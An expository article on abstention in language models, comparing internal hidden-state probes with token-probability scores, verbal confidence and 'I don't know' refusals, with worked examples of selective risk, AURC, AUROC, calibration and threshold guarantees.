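# Abstaining on Internal Signals: How Reading a Language Model's Representations Compares with Its Own Stated or Probability-Based Abstention

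## What abstention is and what the decision can rest on

In research on language models, abstention means withholding an answer to a question. The model may decline to answer, with a phrase such as "I don't know", or software around the model may hold back an answer the model has already written. Both aim to remove wrong answers and keep right ones. However, fewer questions get an answer, and some of the withheld answers would have been correct because no signal separates right from wrong perfectly.

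A question about German history shows why deciding whether to abstain is hard. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, who was Chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974. The model named Konrad Adenauer, who had left office in 1963. The correct answer is Willy Brandt.

The model's reply was a flat statement with no warning. The output probabilities, the numbers from which the model picks each next piece of text, contained no warning either, since they averaged about 0.95 per piece. The other place to look is the activations, the internal numbers that the model computes on the way to an output. Kazei gives no activation-based score for this question. But a two-dimensional plot of the last layer's activations over all 784 questions showed a tight group of confident wrong answers separate from the rest,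 which is at least a reason to look for a warning there.

Researchers can turn any of these into a score. *Verbal confidence* is the model's answer when asked how sure it is. An *output-probability signal* is a number computed from the probabilities, and an *internal signal* is one computed from the activations.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3-1.7B's vocabulary has about 152,000 entries. At each step, the model assigns every token a probability of coming next. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) write this probability as π(yₜ | x, y₁:ₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t and y₁:ₜ₋₁ is the tokens the model has already written. Under greedy decoding, the simplest setting, the model adds the most probable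 token to the text and repeats the process.

To get one number for a whole answer of n tokens, Kazei averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens that the model emitted:

ℓ̄ = (1/n) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁:ₜ₋₁)

For the Adenauer answer, ℓ̄ was about −0.05, and exp(−0.05) is about 0.95, which is the figure given above. Averaging matters because the product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, whether or not the answer is true. At 0.95 per token, the product is about 0.60 for ten tokens and about 0.13 for forty.

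These probabilities measure how expected the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. Across Kazei's questions, the correct answers averaged about 0.90 per token and the others about 0.86, with heavy overlap. The Adenauer answer scored above the average for correct answers, so any threshold strict enough to withhold it would also have withheld a correct answer with an average score. The model's refusals also scored high, because a stock sentence about a knowledge cutoff is easy to predict.

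Larger models also make confident errors of this sort. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) collected questions that models of 7 to 27 billion parameters consistently answered correctly, then put them in a chattier framing, for instance as a child's plea for help with a school project. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta correctly answered that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride when asked plainly, but in the chattier framing it answered hydrogen gas, with a probability of 0.98. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors produced by the new framing were above the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar range, 9 to 43 per cent, for confident errors despite knowledge. The researchers looked specifically for these errors, so neither range is a rate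 for everyday use. The results do show that a model can have the right answer available and still put a high probability on a wrong one.

A language model turns text into next-token probabilities through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen3-1.7B. At every token position, each layer takes in a list of numbers (2,048 in this model), updates it and passes it on. The numbers are called activations, and the whole list at one layer and one position is a *hidden state*. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the 2,048 numbers at the latest position into 152,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The model then converts those scores into next-token probabilities.

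The output probabilities are therefore already a reading of a hidden state, made to choose the next token. A researcher can read the same hidden state, or one from an earlier layer, in a different way, usually by training a small classifier called a probe on graded examples. Researchers hope that hidden states contain information about reliability that isn't used in choosing the next token. Experiments have to establish whether they do, and the answer could differ between models.

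Where in the text the hidden state is read also matters. A hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the state at the last token of the prompt, which Kazei uses, reflects only the question and is available before the model starts writing. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, read the state at the line break just after the answer, which can also reflect how well the answer fits the question. Kadavath and colleagues made an earlier version of this distinction in 2022, as Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) recount in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They separated P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, from P(True), the probability that an answer it has produced is right.

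A system that abstains after reading only the prompt avoids the computation needed to write a long answer. But Davidov and colleagues point out that the prompt often gives little indication of where a chain of reasoning will go wrong. Their method scores the answer while the model is writing it and can stop at any token.

### Who does the withholding

"Abstention" covers several arrangements that people often conflate. In *self-abstention*, the model itself declines by writing "I don't know" or picking that option from a list. A model can also give an answer with a stated confidence, say 70 per cent, and leave a user or program to decide whether that is high enough. Or a program can withhold a model's finished answer based on a score computed from the model's token probabilities or hidden states, rather than a confidence the model stated.

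With a score, the operator can move the threshold to choose the *coverage*, the share of questions that get an answer. When the model itself decides whether to abstain, there is no threshold to move, and abstention rates vary widely between models. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave several models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, once with four possible answers and once with an added option to abstain. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4 per cent of the questions, and the researchers left it out of their analysis. In a later phase, they gave the other models a rough equivalent of a threshold by telling them to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a given figure. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models on questions from the same source,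 the factual benchmark SimpleQA. All four got between 54 and 65 per cent right, but their abstention rates ranged from 9 to 72 per cent, a spread that such small differences in accuracy can hardly explain.

Kumaran's experiment also separates declining to answer from reporting confidence. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. In a later step it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it or to replace it with "I don't know". The rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, whereas about equal accuracy would be expected if the rating were only an estimate of being right. In pairs of one kept and one withdrawn answer, the rating ranked the kept answer higher more often than it ranked the correct answer higher in pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The difference was 5 to 26 percentage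 points across eight combinations of model and question set when the models rated themselves on a ten-step verbal scale. For token probabilities, the median difference was about 2 points.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is mostly a readout of how ready the model is to commit. If so, a threshold on stated confidence is partly a threshold on the model's own inclination to decline. That inclination is somewhat useful, since in every combination the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. But the gap ranged from 3 to 22 percentage points, and at the low end abstaining removes right answers at almost the same rate as wrong ones.

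Asking a model to check its own work also leaves the decision to the model. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues showed Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. It confirmed 98 per cent of its right answers and 68 per cent of its wrong ones. At those rates, withholding every unconfirmed answer would raise accuracy from 75.5 to about 82 per cent while still answering about 91 per cent of the questions. But about two thirds of the wrong answers would still reach the user, and because the reply is only yes or no, the operator can't trade more coverage for accuracy.

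Yang and colleagues train models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger system. This decision has much the same structure as abstention, but the user may still get an answer.

### Reasons for declining

A model may decline to answer because its answer would probably be wrong, which is the case considered here, or for reasons unrelated to its own reliability. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete system using three functions: a(x), how answerable the query x is; c(x, y), how confident the model is in its response y; and h, how well the query and the response fit human values. If any of these is zero, the system refuses outright.

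Only c concerns likely error. A request for instructions to build a weapon may have a perfectly accurate answer, and a model declines it because of the harm. A question about something no one could know has no right answer to be uncertain about. A score that predicts errors on trivia may not flag either one, and a model that reliably refuses harmful requests may still answer questions about dates when it is likely to be wrong.

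Experiments can make these reasons hard to tell apart. In the study by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. The model may therefore have abstained on some questions because it treated them as having no correct option. Confidence measured beforehand still predicted abstention far more strongly than the other question features the researchers tested. The warning therefore probably doesn't overturn their result, but it does make the abstention rates harder to interpret.

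Kazei's data show that a model's refusals can match its errors poorly. Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of the 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. On 153 obscure questions about earlier events, including the Brandt question, it gave 102 wrong answers and refused none. Kazei suggests that a cue in the question, typically a recent year, triggers the refusal.

Refusals and wrong answers can be hard to tell apart. When asked who was US Treasury Secretary in January 2025, the model replied that there was no Secretary of the Treasury. The grader, which was the same Qwen model in a separate run, counted this as a refusal. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded the full set with web search, it reclassified 38 refusals as wrong answers.

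*What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (2026) counts an incorrect reply as a hallucination only if it expresses no uncertainty. It also hypothesizes that methods that use only the text should work best when a reply expresses uncertainty, because the wording then contains a cue, and that errors like the Adenauer example, which contain no such cue, require information beyond the output.

### The reject option

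Engineers met the same problem in machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) attached separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the cost-based model of the problem. For example, suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for a withheld one. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the system should withhold it whenever 1 − p is greater than d. El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised the related task of selective classification in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed a method for black-box classifiers in 2017. Davidov and colleagues extend the idea to language models,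 where the choice to stop can arise at every token.

The rule requires p, which is unknown, so verbal confidence, token probabilities and hidden states serve as substitutes. A substitute can be useful without being an accurate probability. To withhold the worst tenth of a model's answers, for example, a score only has to rank the wrong answers lowest. A fair comparison therefore holds coverage equal by withholding the same share of questions under every signal. It then measures which signal leaves the fewest errors among the remaining answers, and whether that advantage holds on new questions.

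New questions are the hardest test for internal signals, because someone has to fit a probe to graded examples, whereas anyone can ask a model how sure it is. Evidence is also limited by access to the models. Kumaran could examine activations only in two Gemma models, while GPT-4o supplied text and token probabilities through OpenAI's interface. Most evidence about internal signals therefore comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answering questions that a grader can check.

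## How abstaining changes accuracy

Suppose a system receives N questions and answers some of them. Write A for the set of answered questions, |A| for their number, and eᵢ for the error on question i, which is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then:

coverage: c = |A| / N

selective risk: r = (1 / |A|) Σ eᵢ, summed over the questions in A

selective accuracy: 1 − r

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies these definitions to language models, following *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), which applied them to image classifiers. Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers nothing therefore has zero coverage and an undefined selective risk.

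A program that withholds answers by score gives answer i only if that answer's score is at least a threshold τ. Raising τ never increases coverage. It usually reduces selective risk, but not with every increase.

### Ten scored answers

In this example, signal A has given each of ten answers a score between 0 and 1. Six of the answers are right and four are wrong. The table lists them from the highest score to the lowest. Each row shows what happens when the operator sets the threshold at that row's score, so that the user receives that answer and all those above it.

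| Threshold | Answer with this score | Coverage | Right / wrong among answered | Selective accuracy | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | right | 10% | 1 / 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.94 | right | 20% | 2 / 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.91 | wrong | 30% | 2 / 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.88 | right | 40% | 3 / 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.82 | right | 50% | 4 / 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.76 | right | 60% | 5 / 1 | 83% | 17% |
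| 0.66 | wrong | 70% | 5 / 2 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.58 | right | 80% | 6 / 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.41 | wrong | 90% | 6 / 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 6 / 4 | 60% | 40% |

The accuracy-coverage curve plots selective accuracy against coverage. Most papers instead show the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage and is the same curve upside down.

Accuracy doesn't change smoothly as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold from 0.94 to 0.91 adds a wrong answer that had high confidence, and accuracy drops from 100 to 67 per cent. The next three answers are right, so accuracy rises to 83 per cent at 60 per cent coverage. At a threshold of 0.91, the model therefore answers half as many questions as at 0.76 and has a higher error rate.

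Large test sets have the same problem when the threshold is strict, because few answers are left. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, filtered the answers of Qwen3-14B by a confidence score with a threshold of 0.85. On 2,000 questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, only two answers passed, and both were right, for a selective risk of 0 per cent. On 500 questions from another benchmark, NQ-Open, only one answer passed, and it was wrong, for a risk of 100 per cent. Samples this small give little evidence of how well the filter works.

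A real signal's curve can be compared with two reference curves, one for random withholding and one for a perfect signal. If the operator withholds answers at random, the remaining answers are on average no better than the withheld ones, so selective accuracy stays at the model's overall accuracy, here 60 per cent. A perfect signal scores every right answer above every wrong one, so selective accuracy is 100 per cent up to 60 per cent coverage. Beyond that, it is the overall accuracy divided by the coverage, which gives 86 per cent (0.6/0.7) at 70 per cent coverage, 75 per cent at 80 and 67 per cent at 90. All the curves meet at full coverage, where the operator withholds nothing.

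No signal can do better than the perfect curve. If the model gets 60 per cent of all questions right and the operator wants 80 per cent of them answered, at least a quarter of the answers will be wrong. In the example, signal A matches the perfect curve at 80 per cent coverage, because the two answers it ranks last are both wrong.

On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16 per cent right. When Davidov and colleagues' method withheld 90 per cent of the responses, 64 per cent of the remaining ones were right. Random withholding would have left accuracy at 16 per cent, and a perfect signal would have raised it to 100 per cent, because 16 per cent of the responses were right and only 10 per cent were kept.

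### Area under the curve

Researchers often want one number for the whole curve. The usual choice is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, or AURC:

AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc

On N ranked answers without ties, this is the average of the N selective risks, one for each possible coverage. For signal A, the ten risks in the table average 0.222. Random withholding gives 0.40 and a perfect signal gives 0.113. (Conventions differ slightly. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides by the width of the range covered, which would turn 0.222 into 0.224. Comparisons are safe so long as every signal gets the same treatment.)

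The perfect signal's AURC is above zero because the average includes the risks at high coverage, where errors are unavoidable. This minimum depends on the model's accuracy, so *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of matching molecules to mass spectra, uses the lowest achievable AURC as a reference. An AURC is hard to interpret without that reference. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, random withholding gives an AURC of 0.10, which is lower, and so better, than the perfect signal's AURC on the ten answers above.

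*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* interprets AURC as an estimate of the selective risk to expect if the target coverage were drawn uniformly at random. Operators don't choose their coverage that way. Someone who has to answer at least 70 per cent of questions has no use for the part of the curve below 70 per cent coverage, but that part makes up most of the area.

It also matters where in the ranking an error falls. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use an equivalent formula in which each error appears once, with a weight. An error at place p from the top, among N answers, has weight

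1/p + 1/(p+1) + … + 1/N

and AURC is the sum of these weights over all the errors, divided by N. With ten answers, an error in first place weighs 2.93 and an error in last place weighs 0.10. Signal A's errors are in places 3, 7, 9 and 10, with weights 1.43, 0.48, 0.21 and 0.10. One wrong answer in third place is thus responsible for nearly two thirds of the AURC.

Some emphasis on confident errors is reasonable, since they reach the user at almost every threshold. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives them too much weight. They construct a case where one system has lower accuracy and a worse ranking than another but gets the better AURC. They also found a real case among image classifiers, caused by a handful of confident errors. These were mostly on ambiguous or mislabelled pictures,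 so the metric was partly measuring mistakes in the labels.

Grading errors should concern anyone who evaluates language models with an automatic grader. Terven and colleagues graded answers by exact match against a list of accepted answers. One person then reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 the grader had marked wrong were right. The sample wasn't random, so this isn't an error rate for the grader. But a good signal will tend to give such answers high scores, and AURC penalizes answers marked wrong most when their scores are high.

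### Ranking, and two signals with the same AUROC

A different measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The ten answers contain 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer in third place has 2 right answers above it, the one in seventh place has 5, and the last two have 6 each. So 19 of the 24 pairs are correctly ordered, and the AUROC is 0.79.

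Suppose signal B ranks the same ten answers in this order, from the top: four right, two wrong, one right, one wrong, one right, one wrong. The wrong answers have 4, 4, 5 and 6 right answers above them. That makes 19 pairs out of 24 again, so signal B has the same AUROC as signal A, but the curves are different.

| Coverage | Selective accuracy, signal A | Selective accuracy, signal B | Perfect signal |
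|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 60% | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| 70% | 71% | 71% | 86% |
| 80% | 75% | 63% | 75% |
| 90% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Signal B is better for an operator who will answer 30 or 40 per cent of questions, and signal A is better for one who has to answer 60 or 80 per cent. The two signals have the same AUROC. B has the better AURC (0.193 against 0.222, where lower is better) because it has no errors among the questions it ranks highest.

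Traub and colleagues propose a replacement for AURC that counts errors as a share of all questions instead of the answered ones. It depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

This is the chance that, of two answers drawn at random, both are wrong, or one is wrong and has the higher score. On five of six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which of 13 confidence scores made the top three. But signals A and B have the same AUGRC, 0.13, so AUGRC, like AUROC, can't separate them. When two signals' curves cross, the choice between them depends on the coverage, and an average over all coverages hides that.

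One can also use the curve to find how much coverage a fixed risk allows. If the operator accepts one wrong answer in four, the model can answer 80 per cent of the questions using signal A but only 50 per cent using signal B. *When should we trust the annotation?* reports this measure as coverage at target risk.

### Calibration against ranking

Scores are calibrated if they match how often answers are correct, so that 80 per cent of answers scored 0.8 are correct. Signal A's scores average 0.72, but 60 per cent of the answers are correct, so the scores are too high overall.

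An easy fix is to subtract 0.12 from every score, which lowers the average to 0.60. This also improves the Brier score, the average squared difference between each score and its outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), from 0.181 to 0.166. But the ten answers stay in the same order, so a threshold of 0.64 now gives the same six answered questions, with the same one error, as 0.76 did before. Every row of the first table keeps its coverage, accuracy and risk, and only the thresholds change. The same is true of any rescaling that preserves the order and creates no ties.

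Luo and colleagues state that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for good selective prediction. For example, a signal that gives each of the ten answers a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, since six of them are right, but it is useless for abstaining because the operator can only answer everything or nothing. A signal that gives 0.03 to every right answer and 0.02 to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two scores removes all the errors.

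Terven and colleagues calibrated P(True), the probability that Qwen3-14B gives to its own answer being true, by fitting a two-parameter logistic curve on 500 other questions. On TriviaQA, the Brier score improved from 0.314 to 0.189, while AUROC stayed at 0.779 because the curve did not change how the answers were ranked. Calibration lowered the scores, but the thresholds stayed at 0.65 and 0.85, so average coverage dropped from 71.0 to 20.2 per cent. The error rate among the answers given dropped from 35.7 to 23.0 per cent because the filter had moved to stricter points on the same trade-off between coverage and error, not because it had become better at spotting errors.

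The rescaling has to be the same for every answer, though. If someone adds 0.1 to the scores of only the history questions, a wrong history answer can score higher than a right geography answer, which changes the curve. A similar problem arose in the Pap smear study, where researchers rescaled the scores separately in each of five parts of the data. They note that the AURC of the pooled data can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate values.

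### Why comparisons need matched coverage

Many papers on abstention report a single score over all questions. Zhang and colleagues show how this can go wrong with two example models. One answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right, while the other answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent of those right.

| | Answers 5% at 99% | Answers 80% at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
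| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Selective accuracy | 99% | 90% |

The model that answers 80 per cent of questions has far higher accuracy over all questions, but the model that answers 5 per cent has a far lower hallucination rate (the share of all questions that get a wrong answer) and higher selective accuracy. These numbers don't show which model is better at deciding what to withhold, because the first model might also be right 99 per cent of the time or more if it answered only the 5 per cent of questions it was most confident about.

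Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate counts it as a right one. Accuracy minus hallucination rate, another popular score, counts it as halfway between the two. A method can therefore gain or lose on any of these scores just by abstaining more. For example, withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate without identifying which answers are wrong. Selective accuracy doesn't assign a value to abstentions, but it ignores how many questions went unanswered.

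To compare two methods fairly, the operator matches their coverage, so that both answer the same share of the same questions. If one method lets the model decide when to abstain, the operator adjusts the other method's threshold until the shares match.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to abstain using several published methods, including UCPO and TruthRL, and tested it on the Natural Questions benchmark. For comparison, they withheld answers from the unmodified model using a score based on how closely ten additional sampled answers agreed in meaning.

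| Training method | Coverage | Selective risk after training | Selective risk of the original model with a threshold, same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCPO | 14.7% | 27.4% | 19.8% |
| TruthRL | 50.6% | 40.5% | 46.3% |

UCPO has a much lower selective risk than TruthRL, but it also answers far fewer questions, so selective risk alone doesn't show which method is better. When each method is compared with a plain threshold on the untrained model at the same coverage, UCPO does worse than the threshold by more than 7 percentage points, and TruthRL does better by about 6. Training can also change the model's answers, so a lower risk at matched coverage doesn't necessarily come from better abstention.

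That complication disappears when two signals score the same answers from the same model and are compared at the same coverage. Both withhold the same number of answers, so the one that leaves fewer errors must have withheld more wrong answers. Rejection precision, the share of withheld answers that are wrong, therefore always ranks the signals in the same order as selective accuracy. At 60 per cent coverage, signals A and B each withhold four answers. Three of A's are wrong and two of B's are, so rejection precision is 75 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B.

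Coarse scores make it harder to match coverage. A ten-step confidence scale allows at most ten thresholds. If a model puts 40 per cent of its answers on the top step, no threshold can produce a coverage of 20 per cent. A researcher can break the ties at random, which makes that part of the curve flat, or compare only at the coverages the scale allows. Token probabilities and activations give finer scores and rarely have this problem.

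### Setting the threshold from costs

An operator can use a fair comparison to pick a signal for a given coverage, but choosing the coverage itself requires deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p · 1 − (1 − p) · L

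This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when p + pL > L, which means

p > L / (1 + L)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (L = 1), the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With L = 3, it should answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.75, and with L = 9, above 0.90.

This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with the penalty d for a withheld answer equal to 1/(1 + L). Terven and colleagues use a third scale, scoring a right answer 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, so the threshold for answering is τ. At τ = 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one −0.85, so L is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7.

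Applying the rule to signal A, with its scores taken at face value as probabilities, gives the following totals.

| L | Bar | Answers above the bar | Total score | Total if all ten are answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 8 (6 right, 2 wrong) | +4 | +2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 6 (5 right, 1 wrong) | +2 | −6 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 3 (2 right, 1 wrong) | −7 | −30 |

For L = 1 and L = 3, no other threshold would have earned more. For L = 9, the rule accepts the wrong answer with a score of 0.91, and the system does worse than if it had abstained. The derivation is still valid, but it assumes that p is the true probability of being right, and the score of 0.91 may not be that probability.

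Calibration matters here even though it doesn't change the curve. In the TriviaQA experiment, the filter averaged −0.075 points per question on Terven and colleagues' scale with raw scores, which is worse than never answering, and +0.024 with calibrated scores. The ranking was identical, but the inflated raw scores put the system at the wrong point on the curve. An operator with enough graded questions can instead try every threshold on them and keep the one that earns the most points.

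A single L is sometimes too crude, because one kind of error can do more harm than another. For scientific fact-checking, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) assume in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that endorsing an unsupported claim does more harm than rejecting a supported one. An operator who agrees would want a higher threshold for answering "supported" than for answering "refuted", and would have to estimate the probability of each kind of error separately.

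### Thresholds with an error guarantee

It is often hard to state how bad a mistake is compared with an abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where few people could say how many needless handovers are as bad as one mistake. They suggest that the user name a tolerable error rate instead, and they choose the threshold so that the selective risk stays below that rate with high probability.

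The method needs held-out questions, meaning graded questions that nobody used to build the signal. Suppose the operator has fixed a threshold, 100 held-out answers pass it, and 2 of them are wrong. The observed risk is 2 per cent, but the true risk could be higher and the sample merely lucky. To see how much higher, find the error rate b at which so few errors would be a rare event. With m answers passing the threshold and k of them wrong, b solves

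Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ (m choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. The right side, δ, is how much risk of a false assurance the operator will accept.

With m = 100 answers, k = 2 errors and δ = 0.05, the bound b is about 0.0616. At that value, the probability of no errors is 0.0017, of one error 0.0114 and of two errors 0.0370, which add up to about 0.05. The operator can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the selective risk is at most 6.2 per cent, about three times the observed 2 per cent. More data tightens the bound. With 10 errors among 500 answers, the observed rate is still 2 per cent, but the bound falls to 3.4 per cent.

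The calculation assumes that the operator fixed the threshold before looking at these grades. Someone who tries several thresholds and keeps the best-looking one is more likely to get a low error rate by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this with an algorithm that sorts the held-out answers by score and runs a binary search for the threshold. The search takes about log₂ n steps for n held-out questions, and each step's bound uses δ divided by the number of steps. With 1,000 held-out questions there are 10 steps, so δ = 0.05 becomes 0.005 per step. If 500 answers pass with 10 errors, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 3.4 to 4.2 per cent.

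They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that misclassified about 6.5 per cent of them. They used roughly 5,000 held-out images and a δ of 0.001. For a target of 1 per cent, the algorithm guaranteed a risk of at most 0.99 per cent. On about 5,000 further images, the network's error rate was 0.92 per cent at 79 per cent coverage. For a target of 5 per cent, the error rate was 4.86 per cent at 96 per cent coverage.

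The guarantee holds for a poor score as well as a good one, but a model using a poor score will have to withhold far more answers to meet a strict target, and may not meet it at all. Judging a signal by its guaranteed error rate therefore also requires knowing the coverage. The guarantee also applies only to errors as the grader counts them, so if the grader marks some wrong answers as right, users will see more errors than the bound allows.

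Conformal abstention offers a guarantee of a different sort. In a standard version, the operator counts how many of n held-out questions would receive a wrong answer at a given threshold. If that count is k, the operator picks the lowest threshold at which, there and at every stricter setting,

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With n = 999 and α = 0.05, up to 49 wrong answers may pass. The chance that a new question receives a wrong answer, averaged over the possible held-out samples, is then at most 5 per cent.

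The 5 per cent is a share of all questions, including the ones the system doesn't answer. As Terven and colleagues point out, this differs from the error rate among the answers released. If the system answers only 20 per cent of questions and gives wrong answers to 5 per cent of all questions, a quarter of its answers are wrong. The conformal bound limits coverage multiplied by selective risk, which is the hallucination rate from the comparison of two models above. A system can therefore satisfy it by answering few questions, even if many of its answers are wrong. A user who wants to know how far to trust a given answer needs the binomial bound.

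Both guarantees depend on new questions resembling the held-out ones. The binomial bound requires all the questions to be independent draws from the same source. The conformal bound requires only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition under which the held-out questions and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. If a threshold is set on trivia questions and users then start asking about medicine, neither condition holds, and the bounds no longer apply to the errors users will see.

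## Abstaining on the model's own outputs: probabilities, stated confidence and "I don't know"

A threshold requires a score. Scores from a model's outputs are the easiest to obtain, because they require no training and no access to its activations. The methods in the last two rows of the table use no score and let the model decide whether to decline.

| Signal | Extra computation | What the operator has to see | Can the operator move the threshold? |
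|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, margin or entropy | none | token probabilities | yes |
| Mean or summed log-probability | none | token probabilities | yes |
| P(True) | one short pass | token probabilities | yes |
| Semantic entropy | several more answers, and a comparison of their meanings | text | yes, in steps |
| Verbal confidence | one short reply | text | yes, in steps |
| "I don't know" option | none | text | no |
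| Instructed threshold | none | text | only by rewriting the prompt |

Operators often can't see token probabilities. In the June 2026 paper on commitment and correctness, Kumaran tested four reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Option probabilities were available for only two of them, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 235B. For Kimi K2 Think and GPT-OSS-120B, only text was available.

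### Scores from token probabilities

In a typical multiple-choice test, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model gives each of the K options a probability pᵢ of coming next. The simplest score is the highest of these probabilities. The margin is the difference between the highest and the second highest. An entropy score uses all of them:

1 − H / log K, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

This is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when the options share it equally.

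These scores can rank answers differently. Suppose a model gives the four options of one question probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the options of another 0.5, 0.167, 0.167 and 0.167. The highest probability is 0.5 for both. The margin is larger for the second question (0.33 against 0), but the entropy score is larger for the first (0.50 against 0.10). A threshold on the margin would therefore withhold the first answer before the second, and a threshold on the entropy score would do the opposite.

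When the options are whole phrases, someone has to decide how to combine the probabilities of their tokens. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compares two ways of scoring an option a with L tokens:

s_sum(a) = Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | q, t₁:ⱼ₋₁)

s_avg(a) = s_sum(a) / L

Here q is the question and tⱼ is the option's j-th token. For either version, exp(s(aᵢ)) / Σₘ exp(s(aₘ)) turns the scores into probabilities over the options. The option with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence.

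The sum favours short options, because every additional token lowers it. Taking the mean corrects for length but can discard evidence. Suppose two options have ten tokens each and their sums differ by 5. The sum gives the higher-scoring option a confidence of 0.99, while the mean shrinks the difference to 0.5 and the confidence to 0.62. If two one-token options had scores that differed by only 0.5, the higher-scoring one would also get 0.62, although the model favours it much less strongly. This may partly explain why the mean does badly in Phalod's results.

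Free text has no options to compare, so the usual score is the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens. This score typically fails when a wrong answer is worded predictably, as in the Adenauer example, where the wrong statement had a probability of about 0.95 per token.

### Scores from asking again

P(True) takes a second, short pass. The operator shows the model the question with its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the two words. Phalod adds up the probabilities of common variants of each word, such as capitalised forms, and computes

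P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

The model doesn't have to write anything, and the score is as fine-grained as any other token probability. However, the score depends on the wording of the check and on how well the model can judge an answer it has just produced.

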